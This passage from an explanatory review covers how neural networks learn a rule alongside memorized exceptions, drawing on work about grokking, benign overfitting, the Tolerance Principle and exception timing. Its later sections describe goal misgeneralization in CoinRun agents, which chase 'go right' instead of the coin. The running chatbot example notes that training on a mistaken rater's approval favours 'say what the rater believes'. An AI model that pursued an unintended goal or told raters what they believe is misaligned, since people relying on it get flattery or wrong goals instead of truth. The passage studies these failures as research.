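- The networks may have lost the ability to change. The estimated complexity of all the models fell late in training, at roughly the time when a switch would have been due in the models with many tasks. In an earlier study of a similar network, many weights shrank to almost zero during such a fall.

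If the last explanation is right, the trade-off between loss and complexity governs training only during an early period, and a solution still in place when that period ends may remain however much more data the model trains on. The timing of regularization would then matter as well as its strength. Carroll and colleagues found only preliminary support for this.

Wurgaft and colleagues' results favour the view that training was too short. In their regression models with 256 or 512 tasks, the balance kept moving towards memorizing throughout training, even though the models still behaved more like ridge regression at the end. This contradicts an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that above a certain number of tasks a model only gets closer to the general solution. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained a model with 256 urns for 2 million steps and one with 512 urns for 10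 million, instead of the usual 100,000. The last two switches they observed departed from the formula's prediction, which they attribute to slower progress towards memorizing late in training. In practice, a switch could also never happen, because $N^*$ grows without limit as the two strategies' predictions converge and $L_g-L_m$ approaches zero.

Their own theory predicts that a model will eventually follow the memorizing strategy completely, but models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each training step) often levelled off partway. Lowering the rate over time brought some models closer to the prediction, but in one regression setting this effect disappeared when the learning rate took 5,000 steps, rather than 500, to rise to its full value at the start of training. The formula also doesn't cover the beginning of training, when a model follows neither strategy and may give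 the same answer every time. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to behavior on the training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks remains untested.

Other explanations of the same switch don't involve complexity. Carroll and colleagues discuss two. In one, networks learn to use the examples in their input faster than they learn to store labels. In the other, using the examples is at first more accurate for rare categories, until the network has seen enough of each category to do better from memory. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* gives a third explanation, in which the general solution is a coarse version of the memorizing one. All three predict that a general solution comes first and then fades. To distinguish them from an explanation based on complexity, an experiment would have to change the complexity of the memorizing solution without changing its accuracy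 or how fast the network learns it, and none of these experiments did that.

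## Can one network keep the rule and memorize the exceptions?

In the regression experiments, transformers that switched to memorizing lost the general solution. In the chatbot example, the model could instead keep the plain rule and memorize the exceptions alongside it. Learning theory long gave little reason to expect a model to do both. According to an old maxim, generalization begins where memorization ends. Guarantees like the one based on VC dimension seem to support this, because they only cover models too limited to fit arbitrary labels.

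In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues weakened the case for the maxim by showing in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* that image-recognition networks could fit completely random labels. Networks of the same kind did well on new images when trained on correct labels, so being able to memorize everything hadn't stopped them from generalizing. Later theoretical work described benign overfitting, in which a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still makes few mistakes on new cases. Farné and colleagues point out that such a model may still be less accurate than it could be. Some regularization can improve its accuracy on new cases, but then it no longer fits all the training labels.

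Vitaly Feldman went further in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), arguing that good accuracy can require memorizing rare cases. Suppose a collection of 10,000 bird photographs includes 500 species with one photograph each. A learner can't tell whether an odd label is a mistake or the only example of a rare species. If it ignores all the odd labels, it will misidentify the rare species in new photographs, and those species make up about 5 percent of the photographs.

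Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel reported a related result in 1998 in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*. Their four tasks were pronouncing a letter given its neighbours, assigning parts of speech, finding simple noun phrases, and deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. Instead of learning rules, their program stored every training case and gave a new case the label of the most similar stored one. When the researchers deleted stored cases that looked exceptional, for instance because they predicted the labels of similar cases poorly, accuracy on new cases tended to fall. Decision trees also often did worse than the full memory, and the drop was linked to how far they abstracted away from exceptions.

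Daelemans and colleagues think storing exceptions helped because exceptions in language tend to come in small groups. The "ea" in "hearts" has an unusual pronunciation, but a program that has stored "hearts" will also get "hearty" right. So the benefit came from exceptions that had something in common, as "sling" does with "fling" and "cling". This benefit isn't evidence that storing an isolated exception helps with any other case.

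### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné and colleagues' randomly labelled examples have no pattern at all. Their Rules-and-Facts model is simple enough to solve mathematically:

1. Draw $n$ inputs, each a list of $d$ random numbers.
2. Draw a hidden list of $d$ weights, called the teacher. The teacher labels an input +1 or −1 according to the sign of its weighted sum.
3. For a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, replace the teacher's label with a coin flip. These are the facts.
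4. Train a learner on all $n$ examples, then measure its error on the rule (with new inputs) and on the facts.

A learner that knew the teacher's weights perfectly would never break the rule, but it would get half of the facts wrong.

The simplest learner is linear, like the teacher. If its weights are at an angle $\theta$ to the teacher's, it breaks the rule on a fraction $\theta/180°$ of new inputs. To store a fact, it has to turn its weights until that example falls on the required side of its decision boundary, which also changes its answers to other inputs. A linear model therefore has to trade accuracy on the rule against memorizing the facts. Farné and colleagues found no strength of regularization at which its errors on the rule and on the facts were both reasonably low.

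The more flexible learners are two-layer networks with a random first layer that stays fixed, so that training only adjusts the output weights. If the first layer is infinitely wide, the network is equivalent to kernel regression, which answers by comparing a new input with every training input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{\nu=1}^{n}w_\nu K(\rho_\nu)$$

Here $\rho_\nu$ is the overlap between $x$ and training input $\nu$. It is 1 if they are the same and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The kernel $K$ turns this overlap into a similarity score, and $w_\nu$ is a weight that training sets for each example. The activation function of the first layer determines the kernel. For the purposes of this model, each kernel in the class that Farné and colleagues consider can be replaced by

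$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

so the two parameters $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ are all that matters about it.

If each input has 3,000 numbers, two different inputs typically overlap by about 0.02. The square of that overlap is about 0.0003, so the squared term adds almost nothing to a comparison between different inputs, but it adds the full $\mu_\star^2$ to a comparison of an input with itself. The model can therefore use the squared term to store a label with little effect on its answers to other inputs. It learns the rule through the linear term, which carries information from one example to another.

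The squared term also does some of the work of regularization. With squared error as the loss, the equations for $w_\nu$ add the penalty strength $\lambda$ to each example's similarity with itself, just where $\mu_\star^2$ appears. The rule that the model learns therefore depends on the sum of the two. They differ when a training example comes up again, because $\mu_\star^2$ is still part of the similarity score and helps restore the stored label, whereas $\lambda$ isn't. By Farné and colleagues' formula for the best regularization, the rule error is lowest when

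$$\lambda+\mu_\star^2=\mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right)$$

With 10 percent facts, the right-hand side is about $0.94\,\mu_1^2$. If the kernel's squared term supplies exactly this amount, the model can learn the rule as well as any of these kernels and still store every fact, with no further regularization. If the squared term is smaller, $\lambda$ has to make up the difference, and the model fails to store some facts. If it is larger, the model stores all the facts but learns the rule less well, because $\lambda$ can't be negative.

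The table applies their formulas to 10 percent facts and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension. Erf is an S-shaped activation function.

| Learner | $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ | Rule error, $\lambda$ tuned for the rule | Facts wrong | Rule error, $\lambda$ near zero | Facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20.8% | 24% | 22.9% | 20% |
| erf | 0.09 | 20.8% | 17% | 22.1% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 20.8% | 1% | 21.2% | 0% |
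| Ideal kernel | 0.94 | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% | 0% |

After tuning, the four learners apply the rule equally well to new inputs, but the linear model gets about a quarter of the facts wrong and the ReLU network almost none. Storing every fact increases a ReLU network's rule error by only 0.4 percentage points.

No learner could do much better on the rule with so few examples. Even a learner that knows how the data arise, and lacks only the teacher's weights and the list of facts, has a rule error of at least 0.2008, or an angle of about 36 degrees. Farné and colleagues also tried the hinge loss, which ignores examples that the model already gets right by a safe margin. With $\lambda$ tuned for the rule alone, the lowest rule errors were 0.2094 for the linear model, 0.2068 for erf and 0.2031 for ReLU. No kernel reached the lowest rule error with this loss while storing every fact, though the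 ReLU network again came close.

More data reduces the rule error even if the model still stores every fact. When the model is trained on squared error and 10 percent of the examples are facts, the rule error is about $0.31/\sqrt{n/d}$ for any kernel, provided there are many examples. At 100 examples per dimension, this is about 3 percent. Quadrupling the data halves the rule error, but it would cut the best possible learner's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that faster rate while also storing the facts.

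### Cats, dogs and cars

In the theory, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed. To see what changes when that layer is trained, Farné and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The facts to memorize were 1,228 photographs of cars with random labels, about 20 percent of the 6,144 training images.

The researchers trained networks without regularization, froze everything except the output layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. With a random two-layer network, the output layer could memorize all the cars, but the version that best told cats from dogs got many of the cars' assigned labels wrong. Training the two-layer network improved both results but did not fully remove the conflict. With a trained four-layer network, the version that was best on new cats and dogs still gave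 every car its assigned label. Networks trained end to end with different penalties showed the same tendency, although some of those runs stopped before converging.

Farné and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth is the cause. The design may also make the task easier than it sounds. All the facts are cars and none of the rule cases are, so a network that recognizes cars can treat them separately without disturbing what it has learned about cats and dogs. Irregular verbs and the chatbot's bad ratings don't have such an obvious feature marking them as exceptions.

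### Wrong sums

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, mixed the exceptions in with the ordinary cases. They used modular addition, the task from the grokking experiments, with remainders after division by 97, which gives 9,409 possible sums. They trained a two-layer network on half of these sums and gave random answers to 35 percent of the training sums, making about 1,650 of the 4,700 exceptions. Nothing about the two numbers in a sum indicates whether its answer is wrong.

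Without any explicit regularization, the network got nearly all the training sums "right", including the ones with wrong answers, and also solved nearly all the new sums correctly. Adding weight decay changed what it did with the exceptions:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on training labels | Accuracy on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 100% | near 100% |
| 5 | between 65% and 100% | near 100% |
| 15 | about 65% | 100% |
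| 20 | chance | chance |

At a weight decay of 15, the network did worse on its training data than on new data, because it had stopped reproducing the wrong answers in that data and gave the correct ones, which it had never seen. Someone who looked only at training accuracy would have judged this the worse network. At 20, it went through the same stage and then lost the rule too, as its weights shrank towards zero.

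Under regularization, the network first reached high accuracy on both the training sums and the new ones. It then stopped reproducing the wrong sums, and its training accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 65. This order fits Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, in which memorizing each additional example takes larger weights. Memorizing a wrong sum therefore adds to the penalty on large weights but lowers the loss on only one example. With enough weight decay, the added penalty exceeds that reduction, while the rule still lowers the loss across thousands of sums by more than its weights add to the penalty.

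Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also helped the two-layer network get rid of the exceptions. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the rule is more robust to dropout because several units do almost the same job, so losing one matters less. In transformers and three-layer networks, however, dropout mostly prevented full memorization without helping the network learn the rule, and only weight decay made these networks ignore the exceptions completely. With plenty of training data, the two-layer network corrected some of the wrong sums even without regularization.

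This suggests that the chatbot's developer could use regularization to reduce the effect of bad ratings caused by random misclicks. It may not work as well on bad ratings that share a cause, because a single rival rule could cover them without needing extra weights for each one.

### Where are the exceptions stored?

Doshi and colleagues could find the exceptions in their network because they knew what the rule should look like. A two-layer network can do modular addition with units whose weights rise and fall in regular waves. The researchers measured how wave-like each set of weights was by splitting it into frequencies:

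$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_f|\tilde U_f|^4}{\big(\sum_f|\tilde U_f|^2\big)^2}$$

Here $\tilde U_f$ is the strength of frequency $f$. The score is high if one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 if all are equally strong. In the network that had learned both the rule and the exceptions, the units fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

They then removed units one at a time. When they started with the lowest scores, the network reproduced steadily fewer of the wrong answers but continued to solve new sums and the uncorrupted training sums. When they started with the highest scores, the network could no longer add but still reproduced the wrong answers. So the rule and the exceptions were in separate units of the same layer. Weight decay and dropout left few memorizing units. Batch normalization, which rescales the activity of each unit, left them in place but reduced their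 output.

Nobody knows in advance what a language model's rules look like inside, so this test can't be applied to one. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used a more general signal, the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier work had linked memorized examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues point out that each memorized example depends on its own direction, so the effect nearly vanishes when averaged over many examples. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in a million and zero for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.0001, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1. The average loss should therefore be nearly flat along directions that serve memorized examples and curved along shared ones.

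They split the weight matrices in part of each layer into components and ranked the components by estimated average curvature. They tested this on a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from its training data, reproduced the next 48 exactly. In one layer, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23.1 percent more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26 percent more strongly to other text.

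Removing the flat components made the model recite much less of its training data. Compared with a recent alternative, the method suppressed far more memorized passages that it had not specifically targeted, and it left the model better at predicting text. But the model got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. It could still answer factual questions when the text supplied the information, and it reasoned logically about as well as before.

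The loss of arithmetic counts against reading this as a clean split between memory and rules. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions, whether or not the model has memorized the particular example. Their method separates components that matter for many inputs from those that matter for few, so it can put a general procedure in the second group if few texts require it. They also think memorization is probably spread widely through the network, unlike in Doshi and colleagues' small model, where the units fell into distinct groups.

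Merullo and colleagues found a similar split in image classifiers with 86 million weights. They trained some of these classifiers with random labels on 10 percent of the images. In the last layer of one of them, the 10 percent of components with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorized ones. Higher weight decay typically made the separation sharper. Despite this separation, the classifier got only 68.7 percent of new images right, compared with 77.2 percent for one trained on correct labels only. The comparison doesn't distinguish the effect of memorizing from the effect of having fewer correct labels to learn from.

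Curvature is also less informative about individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures how sharply the loss changes with the input rather than the weights. The values for training and held-out images separate when a generator starts to memorize, but an image's value doesn't reflect how many copies of it were in the training data.

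### What does a larger network change?

In the Rules-and-Facts model, greater width helps a network both learn the rule and memorize the facts. Networks with a fixed first layer could store every fact only if they were wide enough, and wider ones achieved better combinations of error on the rule and error on the facts. As width increased, the results quickly approached those for infinite width.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, got the opposite result with small transformers. One task was to add and subtract single digits, with the four problems that combine 5 and 7 left out of training. The other was to memorize 50 sentences about capital cities. They trained each model on the tasks separately:

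| Weights (arithmetic model) | Success on left-out problems | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 attempts | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

When trained on both tasks together, models of all four sizes failed on every left-out problem. The smallest also scored below 40 percent on addition and subtraction overall. Barron and White conclude that small models have to find the structure in their data, while larger ones memorize because they have room to. The pattern held when every model used the same regularization, and training the largest for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 didn't help.

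This is weak evidence for a general law. Only four problems were left out of training, and each reported score is the best reached during its training run. The smallest model got none of the additions right when the numbers went up to 19, so Barron and White don't credit it with a general procedure for arithmetic. Room to memorize also doesn't prevent a network from finding a rule. Doshi and colleagues' network had about 31 weights per training example, slightly more than the 27 of Barron and White's second-smallest model, and it learned to add while memorizing 1,650 wrong answers. One difference is that Doshi and colleagues trained their network on 4,700 sums, while Barron and White used 196. With too few training sums, Doshi and colleagues' network also memorized them all and failed on new ones.

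The capitals weren't exceptions to the rules of arithmetic, either. Joint training made the models share their weights between two unrelated tasks, which is different from applying a rule to most sums and remembering the sums where it fails.

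## How many exceptions does it take to overturn a rule?

Storing exceptions beside a rule is only worthwhile if the rule still covers enough of the other cases. The linguist Charles Yang (2018), in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives an exact limit for people who are learning a language. Suppose a rule could apply to $N$ items and $e$ of them are exceptions. According to the Tolerance Principle, learners extend the rule to new items if and only if

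$$e\le\frac{N}{\ln N}$$

With more exceptions than that, they memorize the items one by one. Rounded to whole numbers, the limits include:

| Items | Most exceptions | As a share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 percent |
| 100 | 22 | 22 percent |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14.5 percent |
| 5,000 | 587 | 11.7 percent |

In five million words of English spoken to children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, 127 of them irregular. The limit for that many verbs is 147 exceptions, so children should learn "add -ed" as a general rule. "Went" counts once, however often a child hears it. If every use counted, the exceptions would exceed the limit, since most past-tense uses are irregular.

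Under the Tolerance Principle, a rule can have more exceptions in a larger vocabulary, but they must make up a smaller share of it. In the description-length calculation for the chatbot, even the number of exceptions allowed fell as the dataset grew. The results differ because Yang compares a rule with having no rule, whereas the chatbot calculation compares it with a compact rival. With 10,000 ratings, the Tolerance Principle would allow "say what is true" to have 1,085 exceptions, but a rival that fits every rating and takes 500 more bits to state is already preferable when there are 57.

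### Where the limit comes from

Yang derives the limit from the time it takes to look up a word. He treats memory as a list of $N$ words, ordered from most to least common, that a speaker searches from the top. Finding the word in position $i$ therefore takes $i$ steps. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the chance that a speaker needs word $i$ is $1/(iH_N)$, where $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$. Rare words take longer to find, but speakers need them proportionally less often, so each word adds the same amount, $1/H_N$, to the average search time. The average search takes $N/H_N$ steps.

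With a rule, the list contains only the $e$ exceptions. The speaker checks the whole list and applies the rule if the word isn't there, which takes $e$ steps for every regular word. (Yang cites evidence that people process irregular words faster than regular ones, as this order implies.) The rule saves time if

$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e}+\Big(1-\frac{e}{N}\Big)e\;\le\;\frac{N}{H_N}$$

For 100 words, searching the full list takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions takes 9.3 steps, and one with 30 takes 23.3. The rule and the full list take equally long at about 23 exceptions. Yang's simplification, which replaces $H_N$ with $\ln N$, gives a limit of 21.7.

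Yang's limit, which measures time, is stricter than a limit that measures storage. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels and 300 exceptions, stating the exceptions takes about 886 bits and listing every label takes 1,000. By description length, a rule is therefore still worth having if it takes less than about 110 bits to state, even though 300 exceptions is twice as many as Yang's limit allows.

The derivation's weak point is that it weights the exceptions by their share of the vocabulary, $e/N$, when the time a speaker spends depends on their share of actual use. For ten words, the limit is four exceptions. But if seven are exceptions, word frequencies follow Zipf's law and the three regular words are the rarest, a lookup takes 3.2 steps on average with the rule and 3.4 without it, so the rule is worth having. If the regular words instead rank second, fifth and sixth in frequency, a lookup with the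 rule takes 3.8 steps, so it isn't. Ma, Chodorow and Valian (2022) used this example in *Intolerant Data* to argue that the number of exceptions alone can't determine whether a rule is worthwhile. Their calculation scales down the exceptions' share twice, which reverses the two results, but their objection still holds. English is close to the case that favours the rule, because its irregular verbs tend to be common.

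Ma and colleagues also checked the limit against recordings of eight children. They counted the verbs each child had used up to the first error such as "I seed it", which shows that the child has the "-ed" rule. Seven of the eight had used more irregular verbs than the limit allows. Eve, for example, had used 93 verbs, 36 of them irregular, but the limit for 93 verbs is about 20. Only Peter was within the limit, with 67 irregulars among 424 verbs and a limit of 70. But the recordings capture only part of what the children knew. They probably miss mostly rare verbs, which tend to be regular, and so overstate the share of irregulars.

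### Rules that fail as vocabulary grows

A rule can pass the test early in learning and fail it later. English speakers can say "assign her a task" but not "donate her a book". Yang ranked verbs of this kind by frequency and checked which ones occur in the pattern. Of the 40 most common, 10 don't, which is under the limit of 11. Of the top 50, 16 don't, which is over the limit of 13. So a child who knows only the common verbs should use the pattern too freely, and children do say things like "I said them no". As they learn rarer verbs, they should give up the general rule and memorize which verbs allow the pattern.

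A learner whose rule fails can also look for rules that cover part of the data. German has five plural endings, and none covers enough nouns for the principle to allow the rest as exceptions. *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021) describes a model that divides the nouns by gender and sound and applies the principle again within each group. Exceptions to a general rule may then follow a narrower one. This makes the principle harder to test, because the number of exceptions depends on how one divides the words. One objection to the principle is that counting words isn't enough to predict which rules people extend. In *A User’s Defense of the Tolerance Principle* (2023), Yang replies that he never claimed it was, and that the principle describes how frequency interacts with the rest of the grammar.

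Experiments with invented languages avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know exactly what the learners have heard. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) summarizes several. Shi and Emond played 16 sentences to 14-month-old infants, for which the limit is 5.77 exceptions. The infants learned a word-order rule when five sentences broke it, but not when six did. They did about as well with five exceptions as with none, so one more exception seems to have stopped them from learning the rule. This sharp change supports Yang's claim that learners either have a rule or don't. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because a fixed limit of one third of the sentences would also fall between five and six.

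In an experiment by Schuler and colleagues, children aged five to seven extended a rule based on how many different words obeyed it, as Yang predicts, but adults tended to reproduce the proportions in which they had heard the forms. A later study of adults found that both the number of different words and the number of repetitions mattered.

Researchers have argued about the past tense since 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce past-tense forms without explicit rules. It went through the same stages as children, including errors such as "comed". Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the errors began when the researchers switched the training set from ten mostly irregular verbs to several hundred mostly regular ones, and that children experience no such switch. Pinker argued that people have a rule for regular verbs and a separate memory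 for irregular ones. The success of Kirov and Cotterell's network revived the argument but did not settle it.

### No threshold in a small language model

Friedman and colleagues looked for Yang's threshold in BabyBERTa, a small transformer designed to learn from roughly as much text as a young child hears. They invented words and wrote sentences of three words followed by the same three in a different order. The rule swapped the first two words (A B C, B A C), while the exceptions swapped the last two (A B C, A C B). The researchers trained separate models on datasets that varied in size and in the share of exceptions. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs of sentences made of new words, checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the rule's order than to an order that had never occurred in training.

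Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose. None of six statistical tests found a significant jump at $N/\ln N$, and models often did well with more exceptions than that limit allows. Repetition also mattered, although Yang's formula doesn't include it. Models that saw 4,000 sentences four times learned nothing, even without exceptions. Those that saw 4,000 sentences ten times did about as well as those that saw 10,000 sentences four times, which is the same total number of exposures. Even the easiest version took the models thousands of sentences, while infants had managed with fewer than twenty.

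The result was similar for a simpler rule, that a string of 16 digits should begin with 1. A few hundred strings were enough, and accuracy again declined gradually as exceptions became more common. A model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would prefer 1 as the first digit as long as more than half of the strings began with it. The decline therefore reflects imperfect learning and doesn't mark a point at which the model should stop preferring 1.

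Language models can also learn an exception from the absence of a form. "Five days was lasted by the vacation" breaks no general rule about passives, but English speakers reject it. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*, Leong and Linzen (2023) found that probabilities from GPT-2, an older language model, closely matched people's judgements of such sentences. The less often a verb occurred in the passive compared with the active, the less acceptable its passive tended to be. So the evidence for this kind of exception builds up separately for each verb. Frequency didn't fully explain how unacceptable some verbs were in the passive, and Leong and Linzen suspect that other cues contribute.

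### Applying the rule to its exceptions

A network can apply a rule to exceptions it has already seen. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with networks that carry out text-editing commands. "Echo" repeats the last letter and "reverse" turns the order around, so "reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A. The researchers changed the meaning of four pairs of commands so that, for example, "reverse echo A B C" always gave A B C C in the training data. A network could produce C C B A only by combining what it had learned about the two commands elsewhere.

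In the main experiment, there were 0.1 percent as many exceptions as occurrences of the rarer command in each pair. During training, a transformer gave the rule's answer for at most 88 percent of the exceptions. The highest rate was 79 percent for a convolutional network, which processes nearby words together, and 68 percent for a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time. The transformer and the convolutional network then gradually switched to the right answers. The recurrent network often stopped applying the rule but gave an answer that fitted neither the rule nor the exception.

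The outcome depended heavily on how common the exceptions were. At 0.5 percent, the networks hardly ever applied the rule to them. At 0.01 percent, the transformer and the recurrent network were still applying it to them at the end of training. The share and the number of exceptions rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Hupkes and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the three designs, because other training settings could change the results.

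Even the most common exceptions in this experiment did not overturn the meaning of "reverse" or "echo" elsewhere. Each pair had its own consistent new meaning, so the networks could learn a narrow rule for it and keep the general one for everything else.

### Exceptions that come early or late

The same exceptions can have very different effects depending on when they appear. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. There were eight kinds of bug, made by combining two types each of wings, body pattern and antennae. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two were exceptions. Participants learned from feedback over five blocks of 48 trials, and a quarter of the trials showed exceptions.

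One group saw 12 exceptions in every block. For another, the number rose from 0 in the first block to 24 in the last, and for the remaining group it fell from 24 to 0. The researchers then tested everyone without feedback and worked out which strategy best explained each person's answers. They also trained one small network for each participant on the same bugs in the same order:

| Exceptions in training | People using rule plus exceptions | People using the rule alone | Networks using rule plus exceptions | Networks using the rule alone |
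|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Mostly late | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Mostly early | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

(The rest answered at random or used some other strategy. With only 16 test trials per person, the classification is rough.)

When the exceptions were evenly spread, both people and networks at first did worse on them than they would have by guessing. We would expect this from learners who apply the rule to everything, and it fits the simplicity bias of neural networks. Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and the amount of random noise in their activity to match people's learning curves, which explains some of the resemblance. But late exceptions improved the networks' final accuracy on exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried.

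The groups also differed in what they had seen last. To check whether this mattered, the researchers gave every network an extra block with the usual quarter of exceptions. The disadvantage of early exceptions disappeared, but about two thirds of the advantage of late ones remained. The networks trained on early exceptions had apparently done worse because their last block contained no exceptions. People got no extra block, so their 19.4 percent may also reflect forgetting.

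Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit of late exceptions by how networks represent the bugs. While a network learns the rule, its hidden units (those between input and output) come to respond mainly to the one useful feature. The other two features then barely affect the network's activity, which leaves gradient descent with only a weak signal for learning that they matter. A run of exceptions late in training strengthens that signal. The researchers measured how many independent directions the network used to represent the eight bugs:

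$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. The value is 1 if all the bugs lie along a single line and 2 if they vary equally in two directions. It ended at 2.37 with late exceptions and 2.27 with evenly spread ones. The difference is small, but networks with higher values generally did better on the exceptions (correlation 0.70).

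If this explanation is right, late exceptions should help most when a learner is already used to ignoring features. Rubruck and colleagues tested this with another 1,027 people, who first sorted a different set of bugs. Some could sort them by a single feature, while others needed a combination of two. Both groups then learned the rule with exceptions. After practice with one feature, moving the exceptions later raised the share of people using the rule plus exceptions in the last block from 41.7 to 78.8 percent. After practice with two, the share rose from 51.4 to 73.4 percent. Networks showed the same pattern.

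In a control experiment, the researchers froze the networks' hidden layer so that training couldn't change how it represented the bugs. Late exceptions still improved accuracy on the exceptions by about 11 percentage points, whichever kind of practice came first. Changes in representation therefore can't be the only reason late exceptions help, but they do seem to explain why practice with a simple rule makes the order matter more.

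### Getting the coin

Exceptions lead the chatbot away from the intended concept, but they can also lead a model towards it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" and "get the coin" were equally successful.

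When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles competently but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In a version where the agent could pass through the end wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so its rule seems to have been "go right" rather than "go to the wall". This can be hard to see from success rates. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but the baseline for picking it up in passing was 55.50 percent.

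Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it, and higher percentages increased the effect. Here "go right" is the plain rule and "get the coin" is the rival rule, though in this case the developers want the rival. Probably fewer than 2 percent of levels were exceptions to "go right", because an agent that only runs right will still hit some of the randomly placed coins. If it hits 55 percent of them, as in the replication, only about 0.9 percent of levels contradict its rule.

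This is much less than the 5 percent of exceptions in Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, where networks kept the simple rule. A likely reason is that those networks could memorize their 500 exceptions. In the replication, 2 percent of the 100,000 training levels would be 2,000 levels, each with its own obstacles and coin position. Memorizing a route through each is harder than learning to head for a visible coin. Levels where the agent misses the coin may also influence training more than their number suggests, because the agent can stay in them until the 1,000-step limit. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

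The variety of the exceptions matters too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a version of CoinRun in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level during training. The resulting agents also went for coins in the rest of the level, where they had never seen one. A similar change worked less well in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues used. Agents trained to find cheese in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agents still relied on location, and they stopped only when the region became quite large. With a small region, many training levels must have had the cheese outside the corner but always close to it, so heading for the corner was still a good way to start.

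Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that the wrong goal can survive training when the share of exceptions is too small. Suppose the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of levels distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly falls short of the best possible average reward by at most $\alpha$. If training only gets agents to within $\varepsilon$ of that best average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this agent meets the standard. With exceptions in 1 percent of levels, training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can still produce such an agent. More levels don't help if the share stays the same and training gets no closer to the optimum. The theorem shows that the wrong goal can survive, not how likely it is to. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2 percent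 of levels were evidently enough to make a large difference.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose making the share of exceptions depend on the agent's mistakes. An agent's regret in a level is the best achievable reward minus the reward it is expected to get. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and training tries to keep regret low on those levels. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary picks levels where the coin is out of the agent's way, so exceptions become common until the agent learns to go for the coin. The researchers prove that if an agent's highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, practical versions of the method prevented goal misgeneralization more often than ordinary training did, though not always.

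The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the exceptional levels. That holds in CoinRun, where the game rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever it is. The chatbot's reward is the rater's approval, so an adversary looking for high regret would pick the 300 questions on which the rater is mistaken. Training on them would favour "say what the rater believes".

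## Do random label errors and patterned label errors have different effects?

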